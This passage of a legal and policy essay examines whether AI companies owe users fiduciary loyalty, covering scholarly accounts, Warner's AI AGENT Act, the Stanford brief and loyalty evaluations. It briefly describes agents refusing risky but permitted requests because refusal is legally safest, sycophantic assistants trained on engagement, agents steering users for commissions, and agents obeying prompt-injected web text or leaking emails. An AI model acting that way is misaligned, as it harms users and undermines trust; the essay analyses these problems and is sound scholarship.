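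On this account, a developer owes every fiduciary duty once its product crosses the threshold and none before, though satisfying those duties takes more for a companion app than for a productivity tool. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant crosses the threshold when someone uses it for months, customises it and entrusts it with personal context. In the loan example, the company would therefore owe the woman loyalty if she had used the assistant since the spring, but probably not if she had signed up that evening. This is odd, because a loan chosen for its commission would cost her just as much in either case. Marks's test could protect a new user better, because he also considers what the company advertised and what the assistant told her.

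A court might well refuse to treat design as an undertaking. Hotels train receptionists to be attentive, and nobody thinks a friendly receptionist has promised to put the guest's interests before the hotel's. A company whose software merely sounds caring seems to be in a stronger position than the self-described counsellor who won in *Marmelstein*. Lange could answer that a receptionist doesn't collect months of a guest's confidences. He is also writing about how companies should organise themselves, not what an individual could win in court, so his argument can succeed as ethics even if judges reject it as law.

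### Three products

A therapy app easily meets all these tests. The company markets it for a role that a professional would otherwise fill, designs it to seem caring, and expects users to confide in it for months. The duty of loyalty, as Marks describes it, would forbid the company from exploiting a user's emotional reliance, for example by having the app plead with her when she tries to cancel.

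It is harder to say which company owes the duty if the app's maker licenses the underlying model from a larger developer. Marks holds the app's maker responsible because it placed the system before a vulnerable user. Lange divides the duties according to control. The developer would owe loyalty in choosing the training objectives, and the app's maker would owe care in monitoring conversations and deciding when to intervene. Lange's approach seems better when the developer's training led the model to flatter users, because the app's maker may have no way to inspect that training.

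Whether a shopping agent meets the tests depends more on the details. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026. It uses a customer's shopping history to recommend products and incorporates an earlier feature that can buy from competitors' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect the recommendations. A customer who gives the agent a definite task and the authority to spend her money supplies the purpose and the delegation that social networks lacked.

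On the other hand, anyone who asks a shop assistant for help expects to hear about the shop's own goods. The argument for a fiduciary duty would be stronger against an independent company that promised to find the best price anywhere but secretly took commissions. Erickson's criterion is of little use here, because a shopping agent can do its job without seeming human. Fiduciary status matters more to a shopper than to most users of a therapy app, because the economic loss rule generally bars product liability claims over an overpriced purchase.

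Scholars disagree about whether a company that provides a coding tool owes its users fiduciary duties. Someone who asks the tool to repair code can run the result and see whether it works. She has confided nothing and depends little on the company's good intentions, so Marks's test would probably produce no duty. Lange, however, includes productivity platforms that people use regularly, and is concerned about users who have built their working routines around a system's particular behaviour. He would apply the same duties with lighter demands, though he leaves open how they work when an employer requires the use. A professional programmer seems not to need this protection, since she can test the product and change suppliers.

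Her position changes if the tool also spends her money. Suppose it rents cloud servers on her account and chooses the supplier that pays the tool's maker a referral fee. She then has the same complaint as the user whose assistant booked an overpriced hotel, and she can't see the reason for the choice either. A court that looked only at the label "coding tool" would miss the similarity between the two cases.

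### What loyalty, care, candour and good faith would ask

Earlier writers had mostly treated loyalty as a property that designers could build into a system. In 2020, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues introduced the term "AI loyalty" for systems whose designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and give priority to users. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposed a procedure with six steps, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists as context, identification, assessment, aggregation, loyalty and care. The designer establishes the setting, identifies the people the system serves, assesses their best interests and, if there are many people, combines those interests. Benthall and Shekman define loyalty as alignment with the assessed interests, and care as following the other best practices that guide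 the system's design. Aggregation is awkward for an assistant with millions of users, because a design that is best for most of them may be bad for some, and a fiduciary normally owes loyalty to each beneficiary.

Lange concentrates on the company's decisions and leaves conflicts between users for later work. For him, it is not enough that an assistant behaves well today, since the company can change it tomorrow for its own reasons. He derives four duties, of which loyalty is the most demanding. It requires the company to use its control over the assistant in the user's interest. The company may still make a profit, but not by putting its own interests ahead of the user's.

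Whether an AI company is disloyal to its users depends largely on what it measures when it trains the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters tend to reward agreement, so the method encourages sycophancy whatever the company's business model. Lange treats this at first as a failure of competence, because satisfaction is an imperfect measure of what is good for the user. It can become disloyalty if the company knows the measure is failing and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Training on measures that really track the user's benefit creates no conflict of interest, but he sees a true conflict when the measures are tied to retention or revenue, because that links the company's decisions about the assistant to its own income.

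Like a disloyal trustee, the company would be in breach even if it harmed nobody, because for Lange the wrong is deciding under a conflict. A company with such a conflict must eliminate it if possible, and otherwise neutralise it by preventing it from affecting decisions about users. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

In the case of the late-night conversations, the company could largely eliminate the conflict by charging a flat fee and no longer training the assistant on how much time people spend with it. To neutralise the conflict, the company could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training, commission independent reviews and record the reasons for its decisions. Lange doubts that current methods can achieve this neutralisation. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas the company's commercial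 interest has helped shape the advice of an assistant trained on engagement. Researchers struggle to separate the two, and if they cannot, the company has to stop.

This would affect a large part of the industry, and Lange could be clearer about how far it goes. Even a company that charges a flat subscription wants customers to renew, so hardly any commercial developer can eliminate its interest in retention. Lange accepts that a loyal company can have commercial interests, but he also holds that a conflict is a breach even if it causes no harm. Most plausibly, he objects to training on retention, not to wanting customers to stay. An auditor could check whether a company had trained on retention. American fiduciary law is more lenient in one respect, since it lets a beneficiary consent to a conflict after full disclosure. Lange's three options leave little room for such consent, and he argues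 that a warning about flattery at sign-up predictably fails because users forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception.

The duty of care includes an obligation to look for signs of harm. A user who slides into delusion over several months may not notice, because each exchange looks harmless, but the company can detect the pattern across many conversations. Lange would require the company to look for such patterns, decide in advance how to respond, and let reviewers with no commercial ties to it examine any claim that monitoring costs too much. A company that could have detected a growing harm but did not is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. He acknowledges that this closer observation gives the company more power over its users. The company may limit its monitoring to protect their privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm.

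Candour concerns what the company tells its users. A companion app should not express lasting devotion if the company may change its personality or close it down, and the company should give users notice of important changes, with reasons and enough time to leave. Lange points to a 2024 study of the companion app Replika by De Freitas and colleagues. After an undisclosed update altered the companions' behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold. The size of the increase suggests that many users had come to depend on something the company had not promised to preserve, although forum posts are not diagnoses.

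Good faith governs the company's reasons for changing an assistant. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this will be good for them. It announces and explains the change, and expects engagement to fall. Lange thinks the developer, though neither greedy nor secretive, has wronged its existing users, who never authorised it to impose its own idea of what is good for them.

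This is the hardest of the four duties to accept. If the old assistant was dangerously agreeable, product liability would push the company towards the same redesign. Lange exempts changes made for legal compliance, to prevent abuse, or to protect minors and third parties. For other changes he asks for a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets the user choose. Even so, a company that wanted to reduce flattery would have to work out whether it was ending a disloyal practice or imposing its own taste on people who liked the old version, and it could easily be doing both.

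### Could a court impose the duty now?

Marks thinks "Courts can do this work now" through the fact-based approach they already use. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, Solove also stresses that courts rely on factors rather than a fixed list. He quotes the legal scholar Ethan Leib, who calls the fiduciary concept "self-consciously open, flexible, and adaptable".

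Genasci Smith and colleagues think judge-made common law will probably not impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent's actions. They regard agency law as a template for a duty that Congress or regulators would have to create, which would apply only to tasks a user has delegated.

The control argument is a response to only part of Marks's case. Agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship, and others exist without the beneficiary being in control. A patient doesn't direct her surgeon, and the child in *Keech v. Sandford* didn't direct his trustee. A user who fails to prove agency could still argue that the facts made the company her fiduciary.

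The argument is also weaker for AI agents than for assistants that only give advice. A user who specifies a city, date and budget, and can cancel the booking, directs a transaction that the company carries out for her through its software. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves accept that a company in this position resembles a traditional agent. The user cannot control the hidden rule by which the company ranks hotels, but principals have never been able to control their agents' hidden motives either, which is one reason the law demands loyalty from agents.

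Their pessimism seems well founded as a prediction about judges, however, because the Texas court has long been reluctant to find informal fiduciary duties and New York's test is narrow. A judge in a more receptive state could do what Marks proposes without overturning any precedent, but users in different states would then have different rights against the same company.

No American court appears to have ruled on a user's claim that an AI company was her fiduciary. The closest judicial remark comes from a criminal case, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, in which Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) had to decide whether prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence,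 and the FBI later seized about thirty-one documents recording the exchanges. He argued that attorney-client privilege protected them.

Rakoff rejected the argument. Drawing on an article by Ira Robbins, he wrote that privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties. He wrote that "[n]o such relationship exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform like Claude. This would prove little in a fiduciary suit against an AI company, although the company would certainly quote it. Anthropic was not a party to Rakoff's case, nobody had sued for disloyalty, and the question was whether Claude could stand in for a lawyer. Marks agrees that Claude could not, and argues for a more limited duty.

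The judge's other reasons could weaken a future claim more. Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, so Rakoff found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He also noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, but he relied on an answer Claude gave when the government asked, not on anything it had told Heppner. A court that followed Marks would need to read the user's own conversations, since a general disclaimer might not match what the assistant told a user who relied on it. Rakoff did write, though, that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent.

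In a civil case, *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also assumed, without deciding, that the company had no such duty. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, alleged that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed using ChatGPT and turned them into products. She sought disgorgement of its profits for copyright infringement, trade secret violations, unfair business practices and unjust enrichment, but did not claim breach of fiduciary duty. The court dismissed the case. It held that her ideas were not trade secrets because she had disclosed them to a company with no obligation to keep them confidential. A fiduciary would have had that obligation. Her claim for unfair business practices failed partly because she had not shown a relevant financial loss, which a claim for disgorgement against a fiduciary would not have required. The case shows how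 much a fiduciary duty can matter, though none of this suggests that her allegations were true.

Plaintiffs have mostly chosen theories other than fiduciary duty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines thirteen complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. Such manipulation is close to what Lange calls a conflict of interest, but a state that sues over false safety claims does not have to prove that anyone was a fiduciary.

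Some of the people suing could not bring a fiduciary claim in any case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. He was the user, so OpenAI would have owed any duty of loyalty to him. The fiduciary model best protects a user whose assistant steered her towards a worse loan or hotel for a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that she would usually not know this had happened, and that her loss would typically be too small to justify a lawsuit.

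## What would a duty of loyalty written into statute require?

A statute could deal with both problems. A public agency can demand records that a user never sees, and it can act on many small losses at once. A legislature can also decide in advance which companies owe loyalty, so users don't have to wait for a judge to examine each relationship.

The most detailed attempt in Congress is the AI AGENT Act, a bill by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. His office published a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. An account of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) matches the draft on the main duties, the federal registry and the penalties, so the June wording is probably still a good guide to the bill.

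The bill has made little progress. The U.S. Senate's official record lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican blocked one of Warner's AI bills around October 1. The phrase "AI safety bill" fits Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act, which would require testing of advanced models before release, better than it fits S. 5051, which is about shopping agents. S. 5051 will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

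### Which agents would the bill cover?

The draft applies to a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. The arrangement must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to admit these agents on the same terms as the user, through an interface built for the purpose, and could not give better access to their own agents.

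The bill's official title mentions competition and the cost of switching services, but not loyalty. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from Warner's office, explains the connection. An agent that can open someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards could do that person a lot of damage, so it must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". In effect, companies accept the duties in exchange for access. The public gives up much less than in Balkin and Zittrain's 2016 bargain, which offered companies relief from state privacy laws, because this bill instead gives them a chance to compete on platforms that might prefer to keep them out.

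Of the three requests made by the woman who wanted a loan, the hotel booking is the most likely to be covered by the draft bill, but only if her assistant books through a large platform. If it books directly on a small hotel's website, the bill imposes no duty. The loan recommendation would be covered only if the assistant used a large platform on her behalf to find or arrange the loan. The late-night conversation isn't covered, because the assistant is only talking to her.

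The bill leaves gaps even for agents that do buy things. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. The firm also notes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third parties, which leaves it unclear whether Amazon's Alexa for Shopping would owe these duties when it shops on Amazon. The bill lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write special terms for a platform's own agents, but its only example is ensuring that rivals get equivalent access. A hobbyist who runs an agent only for herself, however, counts as a provider and would have to register.

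### What would the agent have to do?

The draft's main loyalty rule forbids an agent to handle a user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", so a breach requires both a benefit to the agent and a detriment to the user. Suppose a hotel chain secretly pays a company a commission for booking a user an excellent room. Agency law would make the company give up the money, but under the draft it could apparently keep it, since the user lost nothing. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary from Warner's office, supports this reading by suggesting that agents might earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as long as they don't subordinate the consumer's interests.

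The wording is also imprecise, because software cannot receive a commission. The FTC would presumably treat the company's gain as the agent's, but a company facing large penalties would dispute this.

A second rule forbids any "reasonably foreseeable harm to the user", regardless of who benefits. This is far broader than the loyalty clause in the Data Care Act of 2018. Taken literally, it is too broad, because it could stop an assistant from helping a user buy shares, which can lose value, or book a cheap hotel, which can be noisy. Regulators would have to say which risks a user may choose to take.

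The agent must also follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she had in mind. She never stated a price, but her earlier bookings might show what she reasonably expected to pay. The company could not override that expectation in its terms and conditions, because the draft lets no contract or consent waive the duties.

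These rules can conflict. Suppose the user tells her agent to take out a payday loan at a ruinous rate, through a platform the bill covers. If the agent obeys, it causes foreseeable harm. If it arranges a cheaper loan she didn't ask for, it departs from her directions. But if it refuses, it probably breaks neither rule, because both apply only when an agent accesses or manages her affairs. The draft therefore makes refusal the safest response to any risky request. That protects the company but may hurt a user who needs the money that night.

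The duty of care might discourage needless refusals. It requires the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position, which is an odd standard for software. An agent can compare thousands of rooms in the time a person takes to read one page, so it could meet a human standard while doing much less than it easily could. It can also make mistakes that no person would make, such as obeying text hidden in a web page, and a prudent person's behaviour is little help in judging those.

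The data rule is stricter than the rule on commissions. An agent may use what it learns about a user only as reasonably necessary for the service she delegated, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or another secondary commercial purpose. A company that told lenders about her debts so that they could market to her would plainly break this rule. Advertising based on what the user is doing at the moment, rather than on a profile of her, is harder to classify. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office lists this "contextual" advertising as a possible source of income. But her request for a hotel in Chicago is itself information linked to her, and choosing an advertisement based on it looks like using her data for advertising, so the text and the summary seem inconsistent.

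An agent must also keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request, unless she has told it to delete them. These records would help her dispute a booking she never authorised, but they would help less against steering, because the duty covers actions and not the reasons for them. Her log might show a room at $240 but not the commission or the cheaper rooms the agent passed over.

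Finally, the agent may not hand its authority to another company's agent or AI system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent must owe the user the same duties. Without this limit, a company could promise loyalty and then route every booking through a partner that had made no such promise.

### Who would enforce it?

A company would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let companies register by attesting to their own compliance. The agency would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration, or could leave the evaluation to a certification body it recognises. A platform may shut out any agent whose provider has not registered. Deregistration could hurt an agent company more than a fine would, because the company would lose access to customers on every large platform.

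Certification bodies would publish standards at least as demanding as the statute and periodically check companies against them. An agent with a current certificate would have a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would treat it as compliant until evidence showed otherwise. This gives companies a good reason to accept outside checks, but it also makes the certifier's independence very important. The draft excludes any body that a single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. A certifier would still qualify if five agent companies each supplied a fifth of its income, even though it would depend entirely on the industry it was judging.

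The draft would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties. In setting a fine, the FTC must count each affected user separately. If a company steered a million people into slightly worse rooms, it could face a million violations, so the small size of each loss would no longer protect it. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. It leaves state law in place except where the two conflict, so a user could still try a fiduciary claim in state court.

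The draft is weakest on who is responsible. It places the duties on the agent, but as Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, nobody can enforce a duty against software. The company must take "reasonable measures" to keep its agents compliant, and the draft attributes violations to the company when they form a "pattern or practice". So if a generally reliable agent makes one disastrous booking, nobody might be answerable under the statute. A separate clause seems to let the FTC deregister a company for any violation by one of its agents, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern requirement. Congress could fix this by imposing the duties directly on the company.

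### A duty limited to the delegated task

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief published in August 2026, still calls Warner's bill a draft. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a shorter list of four obligations. A company would have to disclose its conflicts of interest, avoid favouring its own products and services in ways that harm the user, use her data only for the task, and get her consent before a high-stakes action.

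The first and last of these would fill gaps in Warner's text. A user who learns of the commission before she books can look elsewhere, whereas a log of the completed booking may never reveal it. A consent requirement would catch many mistakes as well as conflicts, because the user would see the price before the agent committed her to it. Someone would have to decide what counts as high-stakes. A loan application surely does, but a $240 room might be trivial for one user and a week's food budget for another. If the threshold is too low, users will approve everything without reading it.

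The brief would limit the duty to tasks a user has delegated, an approach it takes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs private pension plans in the United States. ERISA makes someone a fiduciary only to the extent that they perform certain functions, such as exercising discretion over a plan's management or its assets. The same employer can be a fiduciary for some decisions and not for others. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the US Supreme Court explained that an employer may reduce its workers' plan benefits because it makes that decision as an employer. It must be loyal to the workers when it manages the plan's money.

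An AI company would likewise act for itself when it sets its subscription price or decides to retire a model, and for the user when it chooses her hotel. This makes the duty much easier to comply with than Lange's, under which a company needs a justification for changing an assistant that people have come to rely on. It also removes much of the worry about shareholders, because the company could pursue profit freely whenever it acts for itself. But the duty doesn't cover the late-night conversation, in which the user delegated no task. A company that trained its assistant to keep lonely people talking would not be disloyal under this kind of statute.

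A legislature that copied ERISA more closely would go further than either proposal. ERISA also covers people who give investment advice for direct or indirect pay. A similar clause for AI could cover a company that lenders pay for its recommendations, even if the user makes the final choice. ERISA's standard of care refers to a prudent person "familiar with such matters", which is closer to an expert than to Warner's ordinarily prudent person. Unlike Warner's draft, ERISA also lets members of a pension plan sue and makes a disloyal fiduciary give back profits made with the plan's assets.

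### Loyalty clauses for chatbots

State legislators have tried to extend the duty of loyalty to conversations with chatbots. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, filed in 2025, would have barred chatbot companies from processing data or designing their systems in ways that significantly conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The bill closely follows the wording of the rule that Richards and Hartzog proposed for data loyalty, and its structure of specific duties under a general one. It also adds duties suited to chatbots. In an emergency, the company would have to put the user's safety ahead of its other interests. It would also need reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and would have to put a user's psychological wellbeing above its interest in keeping her engaged.

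If this bill had become law, its loyalty rule would have covered the woman who talked to her assistant until late. Neither Warner's bill nor the Stanford brief offers a rule that would. But the rule on dependence is difficult to apply. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might be dependent on it or might just enjoy it, and the company would have to monitor her conversations closely to find out. The North Carolina Senate sent the bill to its rules committee in March 2025 and did not pass it that year. California took a narrower approach in October 2025 with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires companies to make clear that the chatbot is artificial and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it imposes no general duty of loyalty. Officials can check fairly easily whether a company has a protocol, which may help explain why legislators find such rules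 easier to pass.

### How could anyone tell whether an agent is loyal?

Every version of the duty depends on someone being able to recognise a breach. Grimmelmann raised the difficulty of doing this for platforms. Agents make it easier in one respect, because a definite task gives an auditor something to measure the result against. But they also make it harder, because a language model does not follow a written ranking rule that the auditor could read, and it may choose differently when someone repeats the same request.

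Stanford researchers and Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, are trying to measure loyalty through their Loyal Agents project. *Loyal Agent Evals* tests agents by their observable behaviour, which avoids arguing about what a model intends. Its April 2026 run used 47 scenarios, of which 40 concern an agent's duties to a consumer and 7 its duties to a business.

Two kinds of scorer assess the agent's responses. Deterministic scorers apply fixed rules and always give the same verdict on the same response. They suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether the agent stayed within a budget. A language model judges questions that need interpretation, such as whether the agent explained a conflict clearly enough for an ordinary person to understand. It can handle many more situations than a fixed rule, but it may be wrong about loyalty in the same ways as the agent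 it is judging, particularly if the same company trained both.

Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of loyalty, because the test has so few scenarios. An agent that behaves disloyally in 7 per cent of realistic requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all of forty randomly chosen scenarios, and it would commit about 70,000 breaches in a million such requests. With seven scenarios, an agent that failed 35 per cent of the time would have about the same chance of a perfect score. A test of this size can expose an agent that is often disloyal, but it is not enough to support the legal presumption that Warner's bill would attach to certification.

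A loyalty test must also count refusals of proper requests as failures. An agent that declines to book anything will never steer a user towards a worse hotel, so it would get a perfect score on a test that contained only improper requests. Counting these refusals is especially important because Warner's draft already makes refusal the safest course for a company. A useful test would pair each improper request with a similar proper one and check that the agent can tell them apart.

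Detecting hidden commissions requires a different method. An auditor could run the same hotel search many times, changing only whether a particular hotel pays the company. If the agent recommends the hotel in 50 per cent of searches without a commission and 70 per cent with one, the payment is influencing the recommendation, whatever reasons the agent gives. The auditor would need access to the company's systems, because an outsider cannot switch the payments on and off. The right to demand this access would probably be more useful to the FTC than the user's right to see her log.

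Warner's bill also assumes that platforms can verify which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, and that agents can deal with platforms and consumers without endangering privacy or security. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, a Tech Policy Press analysis of the draft, says these prerequisites "are not yet in place". The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, 180 days to identify suitable open protocols or publish model standards. Such standards often take years to develop, but the statute would take effect within one year, even if the FTC had not finished its regulations.

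### Who pays for a loyal agent, and for its mistakes?

Davis Wright Tremaine expect the duties to strain businesses that depend on behavioural advertising and user profiling, and to push agent companies towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by other businesses. From the user's point of view, that is largely the purpose of the bill. But the objection has some force, because commissions and advertising pay for services that people on low incomes use for free, and someone worried about her debts would find it hard to pay for a loyal agent. Sponsorship could bring back the conflict of interest that a subscription removes if the sponsor also wants to sell her something. Warner's office has suggested contextual advertising and affiliate links to ease the problem, but each weakens the duty a little.

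If agents ignore ordinary advertisements and look only at price and quality, sellers will try to influence the agents in other ways. Some will write clearer product descriptions. Others may use prompt injection, planting text on a web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction. An agent tricked this way may book an expensive room even though its company earns nothing from the booking. The company has not been disloyal, so the user would have to rely on the duty of care or on the rule against foreseeable harm.

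Davis Wright Tremaine's most serious criticism is that the bill does not allocate the losses caused by agents' ordinary errors. If an authenticated agent misreads a request and books ten nights instead of one, the bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider has to pay, or even when an agent's purchase legally binds the user. The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to study fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, but the group's task is to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government", with no mention of users.

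An older law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, gives users some help in nearly every American state. One provision lets a person undo an electronic transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. *Loyal Agent Evals* treats this provision as a minimum that companies cannot contract out of. The rule suits a user who types the wrong date into a hotel booking system that never asks her to confirm. It fits less well when she gave her own agent the right date and the agent got it wrong, because the error was not hers and the agent was supposedly acting for her.

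## Can a general-purpose assistant owe loyalty?

Warner's bill and the Stanford brief both tie loyalty to a task the user has delegated. Most use of an assistant is less clearly defined. A user may ask it for a soup recipe, have it repair a spreadsheet, and write to it about her dead father, all in one day and under one subscription.

Sceptics give several reasons to doubt that anyone could owe a user loyalty across everything a general-purpose assistant does. Software has no will, so it can't be loyal or disloyal. A fiduciary serves someone for a particular purpose, and a general-purpose assistant has none. The company that trained the model, the company that offers it, the user and even a stranger whose web page the system reads can all affect what it does, so it is unclear whose agent it is. If the company had to serve the user's best interests, it would have to decide what they are, and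 it might refuse her things she is entitled to want. It also has millions of other users, some of whom want things that conflict with what she wants.

These objections need different answers, and answering one can strengthen another. For instance, a duty narrow enough to avoid paternalism may do little for a lonely user.

### Software without a will

The American Law Institute agrees with the sceptics on the narrow legal point. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a comment in the institute's Restatement of Agency that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is "at present" an instrument of the people who use it. Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. Erickson gives the everyday version of the objection, that an assistant is no different from a car, a hammer or a stove.

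Erickson replies, much like the Stanford brief, that the duty can fall on the companies behind the assistant. This seems to answer completely the objection that an assistant has no will. A trust company also has no will apart from that of the people who run it, yet courts have long held trust companies to fiduciary duties. Someone at the AI company decides how the assistant ranks lenders, and can favour either the user or the company.

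A duty on the company is useful, though, only if the company can get its system to behave accordingly. Kolt explains why this is hard in terms of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one person relies on another who knows more and may have different interests. The usual remedies are incentives before the work starts, monitoring during it, and enforcement if it goes wrong. Kolt argues that all three work less well on AI agents than on human ones.

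A company can pay its chief executive in shares so that she gains when the shareholders gain. This would not work for software, which has no use for shares. A developer could train an agent to value its own resources so that bonuses and fines would influence it, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. When a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation, the cause is usually a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix.

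Human agents are already difficult to monitor, because we often hire them to do what we lack the time or skill to do ourselves. AI agents can also act faster than anyone can follow, and in ways nobody expected. A company can use other AI systems to monitor them, but those systems may fail in the same ways, and people may trust the first system too much because a second one is checking it. Kolt does see some advantages in monitoring AI agents. A developer can record everything an agent does, read its written reasoning (which may not be accurate), and run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee.

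Enforcement normally works because a human agent fears losing her job, her money or her reputation. An AI agent has none of these to lose, and switching it off may be expensive once a business depends on it.

Kolt shows that the law can't discipline the software, but it can discipline the company that makes it, which cares about money and reputation as much as any human agent does. Kolt accepts this and would place liability on those best able to prevent the harm and pay for it, based on their access to safety tests, power to change the design, and resources. This works well for hidden commissions, because the company receives the payment and decides whether to let it affect the advice.

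A duty of loyalty fits less well when a system acts against a user's interests and nobody at the company chose that. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes research by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, because someone other than its owner had called the request urgent. A secretary who did this for a bribe would be disloyal. Here nobody took a bribe and the company gained nothing, so the owner could only complain that the company was careless. Cheong and colleagues count such failures as breaches of loyalty, which makes loyalty look technically impossible. If the duty of loyalty covers the company's own choices and the duty of care covers the system's mistakes, loyalty becomes much easier to comply with, though care remains difficult.

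### Recipes, code and grief

Marks argued that social networks make poor fiduciaries partly because they lack a defined purpose, and a general assistant seems to have the same problem. One reply is that the duty can be set task by task. The SEC takes a similar view of investment advisers in its 2019 interpretation, which lets an adviser and a client agree on the scope of their relationship, with full disclosure and informed consent. The fiduciary duty follows that scope, though the client cannot waive it altogether. On this approach, an AI company would owe loyalty when its assistant handles a hotel booking but no special duty when it gives a soup recipe.

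This works when the user gives an order, but conversations do not divide neatly into tasks. The woman with debts might start by describing her anxiety, mention an overdue credit card after the assistant comforts her, and only then ask whether one larger loan would help. If the company's duty starts with that question, the company could use everything she said earlier to pick the moment when she is most likely to accept a bad offer. A regulator could prevent this by treating the earlier conversation as part of the task whenever the company draws on it. The conversation about her father would still fall outside the duty, because she didn't ask the assistant to do anything.

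Lange's account would also cover that conversation, because he thinks long, personalised use of a general assistant is enough to make the company a fiduciary. He argues that the company's duties have to be open-ended standards rather than specific rules because its control is so broad. He therefore treats the variety that sceptics cite against any duty as a reason to make the duty flexible.

Guardianship offers some precedent for a duty of loyalty in a general-purpose role. A child's guardian makes decisions about school, health and money, and nobody argues that the job is too varied for the guardian to owe loyalty. But a court usually appoints the guardian, so no one has to infer the duty from how guardian and child behave. Lange also compares the way users gradually confide in an assistant to the way friendships form, and cites Ethan Leib's argument that friendship can create fiduciary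 obligations. In Rudolph Rivas's case in Texas, however, the court gave friendship little weight.

Long use is also inconsistent evidence of reliance. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year, but only for code and recipes, has given it a lot of context but has never relied on it for anything personal. Her first question about a loan is a new kind of reliance. Someone else may depend on it heavily after confiding in it for three weeks.

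The two replies probably work better together. Over a long relationship, the company could owe the user a general duty not to benefit at her expense from what it has accumulated, such as her history and her attachment to the assistant. When she asks for a loan or a hotel, it could owe the fuller duty to act for her in that task. The general duty would cover the conversation about her father without making the company responsible for her recovery from grief.

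Any rule about scope also affects what companies choose to build. Under the Restatement, an agent with special skills owes more care, and Kolt notes that a similar rule for AI would hold a specialised agent to a higher standard than a general one doing the same work. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to weaker firms. A duty of loyalty could have the same effect. A start-up that sold its product as a debt adviser would owe its users loyalty, while a large company could call its product a general assistant and owe less, even if far more people asked the assistant about their debts. This is another reason to base the duty on what an assistant does rather than on its label.

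### Whose agent is it?

Agency law assumes a principal and an agent. Others may try to bribe or persuade a human agent, but they cannot directly change how she reasons. Cheong and colleagues argue that others can do this to AI agents. The company that trains the model shapes its reasoning, and other companies host it and build applications on it before the user gives it any instructions. Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection. The user often has no contract with most of these companies, and can neither see nor change most of what they do.

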